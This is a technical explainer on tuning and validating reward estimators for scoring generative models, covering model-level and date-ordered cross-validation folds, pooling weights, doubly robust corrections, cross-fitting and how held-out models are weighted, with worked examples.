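The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the plain average for stronger targets on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the target's average on the 50 questions and adds most of the difference between the regression's average prediction on the remaining questions and its average prediction on those 50. If the regression is too low by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels in the subtraction.

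The same idea works for reward estimators when the evaluator can afford some labels for the new model:

corrected value = average prediction over all outputs + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled outputs

Correcting the estimate with labels from the new model removes that model's offset but adds noise from the labels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten labels give the correction a standard error of 0.06, which is larger than an offset of 0.05. For an offset of that size, the correction starts to reduce error at about 16 labels. With fewer, the evaluator depends on the estimator transferring to the new model.

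Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured how much a few known scores help predict a model's other scores. They collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. For each of 27 target models, they fitted a predictor only to models released earlier, revealed some of the target's scores and predicted the rest. The typical target's median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement comes from counting each revealed score as an error of zero. For a target with 25 known scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero regardless of the predictor.

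Cheap automated ratings can substitute for human labels on the new model. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-step method to combine a small number of human ratings with many from autoraters, which are language models prompted to grade outputs.

1. Use the autoraters' scores to learn ten numbers for each model, prompt and rater. The quality of model i on prompt j in the eyes of rater k is Σᵣ θᵢᵣ aⱼᵣ γₖᵣ, where θ describes the model's skills, a the prompt's demands and γ the rater's priorities.
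2. Keep θ and a fixed, and use the human ratings to learn the human rater's γ and the cut-offs between rating categories.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested reward estimators on unseen models by withholding all human ratings of one model, predicting its average human score or win rate, and repeating this for each model in turn. The held-out models were four image generators (Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5), four language models from the BigGen Bench benchmark, and ten from the LMArena comparison site, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call the predictions precise and plot them against the true values, but give no average error. For the image generators and the LMArena models, where people compared outputs in pairs, most of the predicted win-rate differences had the right sign.

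This is encouraging, but the method already had some information about the held-out models, because autoraters had graded their outputs and the values of θ came from those grades. If the autoraters all overrate a new model's style, the prediction will be too high. That could easily happen in the image and LMArena tests, where every autorater was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with different instructions. A reward estimator in the setting of Jin and Syrgkanis has less information, since replayed outputs have no scores.

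### Ordering the folds by date or strength

Random model-level folds mix old models with new ones. In a set of twenty summarizers, only the strongest is always scored by an estimator trained entirely on weaker models, and it gets a twentieth of the weight in the validation error if every held-out model counts equally. For the other nineteen, the training data usually includes stronger models. The next model an evaluator wants to score may well be stronger than all twenty, and nearly all of the validation error would come from easier cases.

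The remedy is to sort the models by release date or strength and validate only on models that come later in that order than those used in the fit. The rounds below use twenty models in five groups of four, with ten labels per model.

| Round | Models in the fit | Models for validation | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldest 4 | Next 4 | 40 |
| 2 | Oldest 8 | Next 4 | 80 |
| 3 | Oldest 12 | Next 4 | 120 |
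| 4 | Oldest 16 | Newest 4 | 160 |

For each candidate setting, the evaluator averages the errors over the rounds and keeps the setting with the lowest result.

Ordered folds use less data than random folds. Random folds give five rounds with 160 training examples each and validate on all twenty models. Ordered folds give four rounds with an average of 100 training examples and never validate on the oldest group.

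Small training sets also distort the choice of settings. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 20,000 logged examples and logs that are off by 0.03, the earlier formula for the pooling weight λ gives a best value of 0.53 for an experiment with 40 examples and 0.18 for one with 200. The early rounds therefore favour settings that give the logs too much weight for the final fit. Skipping those rounds would reduce the distortion, but the last round alone has only four models to validate on.

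Researchers who order their models have dealt with this drawback in different ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos leave out very early targets, which have too few older models before them, and the latest releases, for which the estimator's training data would be almost the whole collection. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes language models that forecast whether training another model on a given dataset will make it misbehave. For each target, the forecasters are given results only from strictly weaker models trained on the same dataset. These results raised their AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Results from weaker models can evidently help predict how stronger ones will behave, but the weakest target has no weaker models, and a new dataset may have no earlier results at all.

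A compromise is to hold out each group in turn and look at the error on the newest one separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula that predicts the results of reinforcement learning from a language model's size and pretraining. It holds out all runs of one size at a time, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. It uses the error on the largest size as its best estimate of the error on still larger models, and treats that estimate as a minimum. For reward estimators, this approach would keep 160 examples in every fit. It would also show whether the setting with the best average error does badly on the newest group, although four models are too few to be sure.

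The time gap between training and validation models should also match the intended use. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models, a fit to the middle third did better than a fit to the oldest third. An evaluator who refits the estimator with every release can validate on the next group of models. One who plans to use the same estimator for a year should leave a year between the training and validation models, which uses up even more data.

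Sorting models by strength requires a measure that does not come from the experiment's own labels. If the true model values have a standard deviation of 0.06, about the same as the standard error of a ten-label average, then on average half of the top group's apparent lead will be luck. The estimator would then seem to underrate the best models even if it were perfectly accurate. Sorting by release date avoids this problem, as does sorting by public capability scores like those that *Alignment Forecasting* uses.

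Random model-level folds suit uses where the models don't need to be ordered. For example, new rewordings of a summarization prompt are not necessarily better than the old ones. Jin and Syrgkanis's summarizers also have no obvious release order, since most of them are prompted versions of Gemma 3.

Whichever folds the evaluator uses, the final fit should include the newest models. Singh and colleagues also further trained the DPO judges, which had been trained on weak models' outputs, on those of strong models. On strong models' answers to new problems, this added 3.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 for Mistral 24B and nothing for Ministral 8B. Training from scratch on strong models' outputs added 4.3 to 7.0 points.

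## The tuning procedure step by step

Jin and Syrgkanis describe their tuning procedure in Appendix A.8 of their paper. The procedure adapts the method of Yang and colleagues by putting whole models into each fold.

### The algorithm

Suppose an evaluator wants to choose the pooling weight λ. The procedure runs as follows.

1. List the models that appear in the experimental sample. Random assignment may miss some models when the experiment is small, and those models play no part in tuning.
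2. Divide the listed models into K folds. All of a model's experimental outputs go into the same fold. (If there are too few models for K folds, the procedure switches to example-level folds.)
3. Set one fold aside and take one candidate value of λ. Fit the estimator on all the logs plus the experimental outputs of the models in the other folds.
4. Predict the score of every experimental output in the held-out fold.
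5. For each held-out model, average the predictions and average the labels.
6. Square the difference between the two averages. Take the weighted mean of these squares over the held-out models, with weights proportional to their numbers of outputs.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with each of the other folds held out, and average the K losses.
8. Do the same for every other candidate, and choose the one with the lowest average loss.
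9. Refit the estimator with the chosen λ on all the logs and the whole experiment.

Only the experimental outputs of a held-out model leave the training data. Its logged outputs stay in.

In symbols, the loss for fold k is

Lₖ(η) = Σₐ ωₐ (r̄ₐ − ȳₐ)²

where

- η is the candidate setting, such as a value of λ
- the sum runs over the models a in fold k
- ȳₐ is the mean label of model a's experimental outputs
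- r̄ₐ is the mean prediction for those same outputs, from the estimator fitted without fold k
- ωₐ is the number of model a's outputs divided by the number of outputs in the fold, so the weights in each fold add up to 1.

The procedure chooses the η that minimizes the average loss, [L₁(η) + … + L_K(η)]/K. The labels are noisy, but they come from models that the experimental part of the fit did not use, so the noise raises every candidate's expected loss by the same amount. This makes the comparison less certain without biasing it toward any candidate.

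Jin and Syrgkanis do not say what K is, which values of λ they try, or how they assign models to folds, so anyone repeating the study would have to choose these. With 20 models, K = 5 and eleven values of λ from 0 to 1, the procedure needs 55 fits plus the final one.

Yang and colleagues prove that, in their original version, the expected squared error of the estimated treatment effect is at most a constant divided by the number of trial participants, however biased the observational data are. The proof assumes that participants are independent and limits how fast K can grow with the size of the trial. It does not cover folds made of whole models, and Jin and Syrgkanis do not prove a corresponding bound for that case.

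### One fold worked out

Suppose the held-out fold contains two models. Model A has six experimental outputs and model B has two.

| | Outputs | Weight | Mean label | Mean prediction, candidate 1 | Mean prediction, candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The losses are

- candidate 1: 0.75 × 0.08² + 0.25 × 0.16² = 0.0048 + 0.0064 = 0.0112
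- candidate 2: 0.75 × 0.04² + 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0012 + 0.0016 = 0.0028.

Candidate 2 does better on this fold. Both candidates nevertheless put A above B, while the labels put B above A. The loss rewards predictions that are close to the mean labels, and these can still be in the wrong order. (With only two labels for B, the order of the labels could itself be luck.)

Adding another fold can reverse the choice. If candidate 1 had a loss of 0.0040 on that fold and candidate 2 had 0.0150, their average losses would be 0.0076 and 0.0089, and the procedure would choose candidate 1.

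### Which estimators use it, and how ties are broken

In the main study of real summarizers, Jin and Syrgkanis tune three of their six estimators this way.

| Estimator | Settings chosen with model-level folds |
|---|---|
| Pooled | Pooling weight λ |
| Pooled residuals | Pooling weight λ and the ridge penalty of the residual fit |
| Logs plus a correction | Form of the correction, its ridge penalty and its strength |

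The correction uses 16 numbers that summarize the extra feedback in the logs. It is either linear in those numbers or also includes their squares, and its ridge penalty is 0.01, 1 or 100. The evaluator therefore fits six combinations in each fold. Trying different correction strengths requires no further fits, because the strength only rescales a fitted correction.

The strength needs tuning because a noisy correction can do more harm than good. Let b be the error of the logs-only predictor on an output (prediction minus correct score), and let h be the estimated correction. Jin and Syrgkanis show that subtracting α times h changes the expected squared error by

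α² E[h²] − 2α E[bh]

where α is now the correction strength and E denotes an average over the experiment's population of outputs. For the best possible correction of the given form, E[bh] equals E[h²]. Any strength between 0 and 1 then helps, and full strength helps most. A correction fitted to 20 or 200 labels also contains noise, which raises E[h²] but on average leaves E[bh] alone. If E[h²] is 0.0020 and E[bh] is 0.0008, full strength increases the squared error by 0.0004, while a strength of 0.4 reduces it by 0.0003. The evaluator cannot compute E[bh] without knowing the correct scores, so cross-validation has to find the strength.

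An older, simpler version of the correction uses a single holdout. The evaluator reserves some of the experiment's labeled examples and picks the correction strength that does best on them. This leaves fewer than 20 labels for fitting in an experiment that has 20.

When two candidates have the same loss to within numerical tolerance, the general rule is to take the more regularized or less aggressive one. Jin and Syrgkanis spell this out for two cases:

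- For pooled residuals, take the larger ridge penalty. If there is still a tie, take the larger λ.
- For the correction tuned on a holdout, take the smaller strength.

When settings tie, the procedure therefore chooses the smaller correction strength and the larger λ, which both keep the estimate closer to the logs-only predictor. A smaller strength leaves more of that predictor in place. A larger λ fits the residuals mainly on the logs, where the predictor has already captured most of the pattern. An evaluator who worries more about self-selection than noise might prefer the opposite rule. For the plain pooled estimator, it is unclear whether a larger or a smaller λ counts as more regularized.

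Exact ties should be rare. Much more often, two losses will differ by less than their sampling error, and the procedure will still take the lower one.

### Sums and averages in the pooled objective

The choice between sums (equation 4 of the main text) and averages (equation 6 of the appendix) in the pooled loss matters more when the experiment is smaller. The table compares the two at λ = 0.5 for 20 experimental outputs and 20,000 logged ones.

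| | Equation 4 (sums) | Equation 6 (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one experimental output | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Weight of one logged output | 0.5 | 0.000025 |
| Experiment's share of the total weight | 0.1% | 50% |

Under equation 4, the logs' share of the weight is

λ × n_logs / [(1 − λ) × n_exp + λ × n_logs]

where n_logs and n_exp are the numbers of outputs in the two sources. At λ = 0.1 this is already 99%. An evaluator who tried λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would be choosing between ignoring the logs and almost ignoring the experiment. Equal shares would require λ ≈ 0.001.

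The definitions also treat the ridge penalty differently. Jin and Syrgkanis define the experiment-only estimator with a sum of squared errors and say that λ = 0 recovers it. In Equation 4, it does so exactly. Equation 6 divides the experimental errors by 20 but not the penalty, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 20. By the shrinkage formula for ridge regression, a direction with d² = 20 keeps 95% of its fit at a penalty of 1 but only 50% at a penalty of 20. At λ = 1, where the fit uses only the 20,000 logged outputs, the penalty is in effect 20,000 times as large. The two ends of the λ scale therefore match the single-source estimators only if the evaluator rescales the penalty.

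The study probably used averages. The appendix gives its formulas as the exact objectives and specifies that the final refit minimizes equation 6. Yang and colleagues also average their observational loss.

### Errors that cancel within a model

Yang and colleagues compare the estimated treatment effect with the trial's estimate in both fitting and validation. Jin and Syrgkanis fit the estimator to individual scores but choose its settings using each model's average score, so errors that cancel out within a model affect the fit but not the choice of settings.

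Large errors on single outputs can cancel in the mean, as model B in the worked example shows. Suppose its two outputs have labels of 0.50 and 0.82. Candidate 1 predicts 0.34 and 0.66, which are both too low by 0.16 but differ by the right amount. Candidate 2 predicts 0.74 and 0.42, which puts the outputs in the wrong order. The mean predictions are 0.50 and 0.58, as in the table, and the mean label is 0.66, so candidate 2 has the lower loss. But its mean squared error on single outputs is 0.109, against 0.026 for candidate 1.

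Errors of this kind matter when the estimator is used to pick a model for each prompt. Suppose two summarizers each summarize two articles, and three estimators predict the scores.

| | Summarizer 1, article 1 | Summarizer 1, article 2 | Summarizer 2, article 1 | Summarizer 2, article 2 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | |
| Responsive estimator | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0 |
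| Flat estimator | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reversed estimator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

All three estimators predict the correct averages, 0.7 and 0.6, so a loss on averages is zero for each. But the responsive estimator picks the better summary both times, the flat one always picks summarizer 1, and the reversed one picks the worse summary both times. Picking at random would have an expected regret of 0.15, half that of the reversed estimator.

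Leaving aside the noise in the labels, the estimator's error for article x and model a has three parts:

bₐ + uₓ + vₓₐ

Here bₐ is the model's offset, as before, and uₓ is an error shared by all summaries of the article, for example because r underestimates how hard the article is. The term vₓₐ is the remaining error specific to that summary. When an evaluator compares summaries of a single article, uₓ cancels, and the choice depends on vₓₐ and on differences in bₐ. Averaging over many articles mostly removes vₓₐ but leaves bₐ. Tuning on averages therefore controls the offsets, which affect both model values and regret, but it does little to reduce vₓₐ, and uₓ can distort it if the held-out models summarized different articles.

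Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a related gap by comparing GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The correlation over all responses was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. Picking the response that GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The overall correlation was misleading because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, which means that much of the agreement was about which prompts got good responses.

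This supports checking choices within prompts, but a ridge estimator may not do as badly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs of responses tied, whereas ridge predictions are continuous and seldom tie. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses directly, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The overall correlation pools prompts, while the tuning loss averages over them, so the two measures miss within-prompt errors for different reasons. Landesberg accepts that overall measures can be suitable for comparing models over many prompts.

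Judging estimators only on single outputs may also mislead. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue that testing language-model judges response by response overlooks factors that affect how they rank whole systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a comparison of 48 judge set-ups in which quality on single verdicts could differ from quality at ranking systems. In one comparison by Jin and Syrgkanis, the logs-plus-correction estimator led on both ranking measures in all 24 settings but had the lowest regret in only six. They attribute such gaps to a few high-regret recommendations that average ranking measures do not isolate.

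An evaluator who mainly cares about regret could keep the model-level folds and change the loss. Squared error on single outputs includes vₓₐ, but also uₓ and the full noise of each label. Comparing two held-out models on the same article would remove uₓ, but such pairs are scarce. With 200 labels spread over about 38 articles, a held-out fold of four models and 40 outputs contains roughly 16 pairs. With 20 labels, there would usually be none. An experiment on live users, who rarely send identical prompts, might have no pairs however large it is.

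### Cross-fitting uses folds for another purpose

Jin and Syrgkanis also use folds in their doubly robust estimate of model values, which adds a correction from the experiment to the plain average of predictions:

value of model a ≈ average prediction + (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − r⁽⁻ʲ⁾)/p

The sum runs over the experimental outputs from model a, n is the total number of outputs in the experiment, and p is the probability of assigning model a, which is 1/20 with twenty systems. When model a has exactly its expected share of the outputs, the correction is the average of label minus prediction on them. The term r⁽⁻ʲ⁾ is the prediction for output j from an estimator fitted without the fold containing j.

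Leaving out that fold is necessary because an estimator fits the labels in its own training data too closely. With an unpenalized fit and more features than examples, every residual would be zero, and the correction would vanish where it was needed. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) introduces the name cross-fitting for the remedy, which is to split the sample, fit on one part, estimate on the other, swap the parts and average the results.

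Cross-validation and cross-fitting are easy to confuse because their arithmetic is so similar. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) notes that cross-fitted errors are equivalent to the errors from K-fold cross-validation. But cross-validation uses the errors to compare candidate settings, while cross-fitting uses them in the estimate.

The best folds can therefore also differ. In *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026) argue that researchers often apply a cross-validation concern to cross-fitting, namely that correlated observations should stay in the same fold. Cross-fitting only has to remove one source of bias, not estimate prediction error, and Balkus and colleagues prove that random splits typically remove that bias even when observations are correlated. The proof requires the fitted functions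 to converge quickly enough and the correlation to be weak enough that averages stabilize as the sample grows. In their simulations, random splits did at least as well on bias and precision as splits that tried to keep correlated observations together.

Holding out whole models could make the doubly robust estimate above worse. The recognizer from the four-model example predicts each model's average score in the training data. For the best model, whose true mean is 0.8, the recognizer fitted on all the data predicts 0.8. Under example-level cross-fitting the average residual is about zero, so the corrected value stays at 0.8. If the evaluator held out the whole model when computing residuals, the recognizer would predict 0.467 for it and the average residual would be 0.333. Adding that to the full-data prediction of 0.8 would give 1.133, which is higher than any possible score. This happens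 because the average prediction comes from an estimator fitted with the model's labels, while the residuals come from one fitted without them.

An evaluator who wants both tuning and cross-fitting can nest them. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating causal effects, tunes most of its prediction methods by cross-validation within each cross-fitting split. For a reward estimator, the outer folds would be groups of examples and the inner folds would be groups of models. Five outer folds, each requiring the 56 fits counted earlier, would take 280 fits. Jin and Syrgkanis use separate symbols for the two numbers of folds but do not say whether they choose λ again within each cross-fitting split.

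### The summarization benchmark

Jin and Syrgkanis selected the 48 articles once from the CNN/DailyMail news collection, choosing relatively difficult ones. Twenty systems summarized each article, producing 960 stored summaries. A language model gave each summary separate scores from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and counted its unsupported claims.

The benchmark has four types of simulated user, who weight the four criteria differently. It turns the criteria into a single score in two ways:

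- The smooth score is the user's weighted average of the four criteria.
- The sharpened score raises each weight to the 16th power and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so a criterion with a weight of 0.4 counts about 100 times as much as one with 0.3. It then subtracts a small penalty for unsupported claims and applies a steep S-shaped curve, which turns 0.88 into 0.27 and 0.92 into 0.73.

In both cases the true score of a summary is its average over the four user types.

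Each run, or seed, uses about 38 articles for training and 10 for testing. The experiment chooses each system with equal probability. In the logs, a routing rule shortlists five systems and picks one, and a parameter β sets how strongly the user's type influences the choice. The 20,000 logged records cover about 760 training summaries, so each summary appears about 26 times on average.

| Comparison | Logged records | Experimental records | Score |
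|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of regret | 2,000 or 20,000 | 20 or 200 | Smooth and sharpened |
| Additional comparison of regret | 2,000 or 20,000 | 20 or 100 | Smooth |
| Accuracy of model values | 20,000 | 100, 200 or 800 | Not stated |

Both comparisons of regret use six values of β from 0 to 0.99. This gives 48 settings in the main comparison and 24 in the additional one. The number of articles is also 48, but this is a coincidence.

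Jin and Syrgkanis average every result over 30 seeds, each with a new split of the articles, new logs and a new experiment, because regret on ten test articles is noisy. Each of the 48 articles serves as a test article about six times, so averaging reduces the noise from the split and the sampling, but not the effect of any peculiarities of the articles. The benchmark sets aside no articles for tuning, so a model-level split can also put summaries of the same article on both sides.

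## Weighting held-out models by their number of outputs

The tuning loss weights each held-out model by its number of experimental outputs, so a model with 14 outputs counts three and a half times as much as one with four. Jin and Syrgkanis don't explain this weighting, but they probably chose it because a mean of four labels is much noisier than a mean of 14.

### The noise in a model's average

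Recall that a held-out model with offset b and n outputs has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n on its average, where σ² is the variance of the noise on a single output. In a fold with N outputs altogether, the model's count weight is n/N, so its noise adds

(n/N) × (σ²/n) = σ²/N

to the expected loss. The n cancels, so every model in the fold adds the same amount. With equal weights in a fold of M models, each model adds σ²/(Mn), which is largest for the models with the fewest outputs. The table shows a fold with 40 outputs and a noise standard deviation of 0.2.

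| Outputs from the model | Noise added, count weights | Noise added, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.0040 | 0.0050 |

With equal weights, the model with four outputs adds half of the noise. An offset of 0.05 in that model would add only 0.0006.

Label noise can favour some candidates in a single experiment, though not on average. The mean of this model's four labels has a standard error of 0.1, so it could easily be 0.1 too high. The loss then favours candidates that overrate the model, more strongly at a weight of 1/4 than at the count weight of 1/10.

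The noise also makes the loss a poor measure of accuracy. If every offset in this fold were 0.05, the expected loss under count weights would be 0.0025 + 0.0040 = 0.0065. Its square root is 0.08, which overstates the typical offset by more than half. Jin and Syrgkanis do not subtract the noise, and they don't need to if they only want to choose between candidates with the same σ².

However, candidates can differ in σ², because some track the differences between a model's outputs better than others. The earlier estimator has an offset of 0.05 and a noise standard deviation of 0.18, while its rival has no offset and a standard deviation of 0.20. Under count weights, the total noise is σ² divided by the fold's average number of outputs per model. The rival, which is better for estimating model values, therefore has the lower expected loss only if that average is above about three.

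The σ²/n rule also assumes that the noise in each output is independent. In the summarization study, each system has only about 38 stored summaries of training articles. An experiment with 800 labels draws about 40 per system, which cover roughly 25 different summaries. Repeated draws average out differences in readers' tastes, but the estimator makes the same error on a summary each time it appears. At that size, the last few labels therefore add less information than the rule assumes.

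An alternative to weighting noisy averages is to combine them with regression predictions. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) does this to estimate a language model's accuracy on single topics within a larger set of questions. Averages are noisy for topics with few questions, so the method combines each topic's average with a prediction based on other topics, which substantially reduced the mean squared error. In tuning, using the candidate estimator itself, the obvious choice, as the regression would pull the mean label toward the prediction it is supposed to test. Giving the noisy mean a smaller weight avoids this problem.

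### How the other models in a fold change a model's weight

Because the procedure averages the folds equally, a model's real weight in the final loss is

(1/K) × (its outputs) / (all outputs in its fold)

If each fold holds one model, every count weight is 1 and the final loss weights all models equally, whatever their counts.

When a fold has more than one model, the weight depends on which models share the fold. Suppose fold 1 has models with 40 and 10 outputs, and fold 2 has two models with 5 outputs each.

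| Model | Outputs | Real weight | Weight if all outputs were pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fold 1) | 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B (fold 1) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| C (fold 2) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| D (fold 2) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Model B has twice as many outputs as model C but less than half its weight. The models also no longer contribute equal noise. With σ² = 0.04, A and B each add 0.0004 to the final loss, while C and D each add 0.0020.

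A different division gives different weights. If A shares a fold with C, and B with D, the weights are 0.44 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.17 for D. D now counts three times as much as C, although they have the same number of outputs. The chosen setting could therefore depend on how the models happen to be divided.

An evaluator can restore the pooled weights by averaging the folds in proportion to their outputs:

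Σₖ (Nₖ/N) Σₐ (nₐ/Nₖ)(r̄ₐ − ȳₐ)² = Σₐ (nₐ/N)(r̄ₐ − ȳₐ)²

Here Nₖ is the number of outputs in fold k, N is now the number in the whole experiment, and the sum on the right runs over all models. The widely used Python library scikit-learn used to offer this weighting in its tuning tool. According to the tool's documentation, *sklearn.model_selection.GridSearchCV*, an option called `iid` weighted each fold by its number of samples, so that the tool minimized the total loss per sample. The option was deprecated in version 0.22, with a warning that the new default of weighting folds equally would change results when test sets differ in size.

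Another remedy is to repeat the random division many times and average the losses. The example has three ways to form two pairs, and averaging over them gives weights of 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16. C and D now count equally, but the weights are still more even than the output counts.

The problem is small in an evenly randomized experiment of reasonable size. With 200 outputs, twenty models and five folds, a fold has 40 outputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so variation in the fold totals typically shifts a model's weight by around 15%.

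### Weights that minimize the variance

Statisticians face a closely related weighting problem in small-area estimation, where they estimate quantities such as average income for places with few survey respondents. In the basic Fay-Herriot model, each place has its own offset from a regression line, and its survey average also contains sampling noise of known variance. Here each generative model corresponds to a place.

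Suppose the offsets follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is normal too. A model's squared difference then has mean τ² + σ²/n and variance 2(τ² + σ²/n)². Subtracting σ²/n leaves an unbiased estimate of τ². Weighting independent unbiased estimates by the inverse of their variance gives the most precise combination, so the best weights are proportional to

1/(τ² + σ²/n)²

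*General Unbiased Estimating Equations for Variance Components in Linear Mixed Models* (Kubokawa, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2021) derives the large-sample variance for any choice of weights, and these weights minimize that variance under normality.

The best weights are nearly equal when τ² is much larger than σ²/n for every model, and proportional to n² when τ² is zero. Count weights are proportional to n, which lies between these two limits.

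The n² appears here because the evaluator averages squared errors, and the variance of squared noise falls as 1/n² rather than 1/n. Weighting by sample size is often optimal when averaging the estimates themselves. *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (2025) notes that sample-size weights coincide with inverse-variance weights in that setting when the noise variance is σ²/n and the true effects do not vary.

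Tuning requires a comparison between candidates, though, and not an estimate of τ². Suppose two candidates have offsets b and c on the same model and share the same average noise ē. Their squared differences differ by

(b + ē)² − (c + ē)² = (b − c)(b + c + 2ē)

The squared noise has cancelled. If the candidates are similar, such as neighbouring values of λ, then b + c + 2ē is close to 2(b + ē), whose variance is proportional to τ² + σ²/n. Suppose also that b and c are equally variable and jointly normal, so that b − c is independent of b + c. The best weights for the comparison are then proportional to

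1/(τ² + σ²/n), or equivalently n/(n + σ²/τ²)

When τ² is very small, these weights become count weights. The table compares the schemes for three models in one fold, with σ² = 0.04 and τ² = 0.0025 (typical offsets of 0.05).

| Weights | 1 output | 10 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Count | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.901 |
| Best for estimating τ² | 0.004 | 0.165 | 0.831 |
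| Best for comparing similar candidates | 0.045 | 0.295 | 0.660 |

When estimating τ², count weights give a variance only 5% above the minimum. When comparing candidates, they give too much weight to the largest model, and the variance is 26% above the minimum. Equal weights give about 30 times the minimum variance for estimating τ² and three times the minimum for comparing candidates.

Uniform randomization would produce far more even counts than these. With 200 labels and twenty models, each model's count would have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3. For models with 5, 10 and 15 outputs, count weights raise the variance of the comparison by 2% and equal weights raise it by 9%. An evaluator who randomizes uniformly therefore has little reason to look for better weights than the counts.

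Evidence from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, points the same way. There τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, review 16 ways to estimate it. When a study's noise variance is σ²/n, several of these correspond to the weights above:

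- Hedges and Olkin's method uses equal weights.
- Hunter and Schmidt's and DerSimonian and Laird's methods use count weights and subtract slightly different amounts of noise.
- Maximum likelihood and its restricted version use weights proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/n)², with τ² estimated from the data.

In a simulation by Viechtbauer that Veroniki and colleagues describe, Hunter and Schmidt's method had about the same mean squared error as maximum likelihood, and DerSimonian and Laird's had about the same as restricted maximum likelihood. All four had lower errors than equal weighting. Veroniki and colleagues also report that Hunter and Schmidt's method underestimates τ². This bias should not carry over to tuning, because it arises when the analyst estimates the average effect from the same studies, whereas the tuning loss measures each offset from zero.

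Count weights also have the advantage of requiring no estimate of τ². With twenty models and ten outputs each, an estimate of τ² = 0.0025 would have a standard error of about 0.002. An evaluator who does use weights based on τ² should use the same value for all candidates. If each candidate had its own τ², a candidate with larger offsets would get more even weights, and the candidates' losses would no longer be comparable.

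The best weights also depend on the assumption that the offsets are normally distributed. Kubokawa and colleagues include terms for distributions with heavier tails, in which a few models have very large offsets. If the offsets followed a Laplace distribution, a common heavy-tailed choice, the best weights for estimating τ² in the table would become 0.007, 0.254 and 0.738. The weight should be spread more widely in this case because a single large model could have an unusual offset.

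### When some models get more outputs than others

Weights also determine which errors the evaluator is trying to minimize. Leaving noise aside, the count-weighted average of the squared offsets in a fold is

average of b² + (covariance of n and b²) / (average n)

Under uniform randomization, as in the study by Jin and Syrgkanis, the counts differ only by chance. Counts and offsets are then unrelated on average, so weighting by count estimates essentially the same quantity as weighting equally.

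Outside such experiments, sampling can be very uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. It found that from January to March 2025, single models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons. The peak was 22% for a model from xAI, 17.9% for one from Meta and 3.3% for one from Reka. These are daily peaks, so the ratios over the whole period may have been different. Chatbot Arena had also cut the sampling rate of 205 models to almost zero without announcing it.

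If the experiment used such data, weighting by count would favour accuracy on the heavily sampled models. For example, a fold might have one popular model with 400 outputs and four others with 40 each.

| | Offset on the popular model | Offset on each other model | Count-weighted average of b² | Equally weighted average of b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0021 | 0.0052 |
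| Candidate 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Candidate 1 has the better average when held-out models are weighted by their number of outputs, but candidate 2 does when they are weighted equally. More data would not remove this difference, because the two averages measure different things.

Researchers who randomize whole groups, such as schools or villages, face the same choice. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) explains that equal weights suit studies of the groups themselves, while weights proportional to size suit studies of the individuals in them. Bugni (2022), in *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes*, provides separate methods for the equally weighted and size-weighted average effects when a treatment's effect depends on group size.

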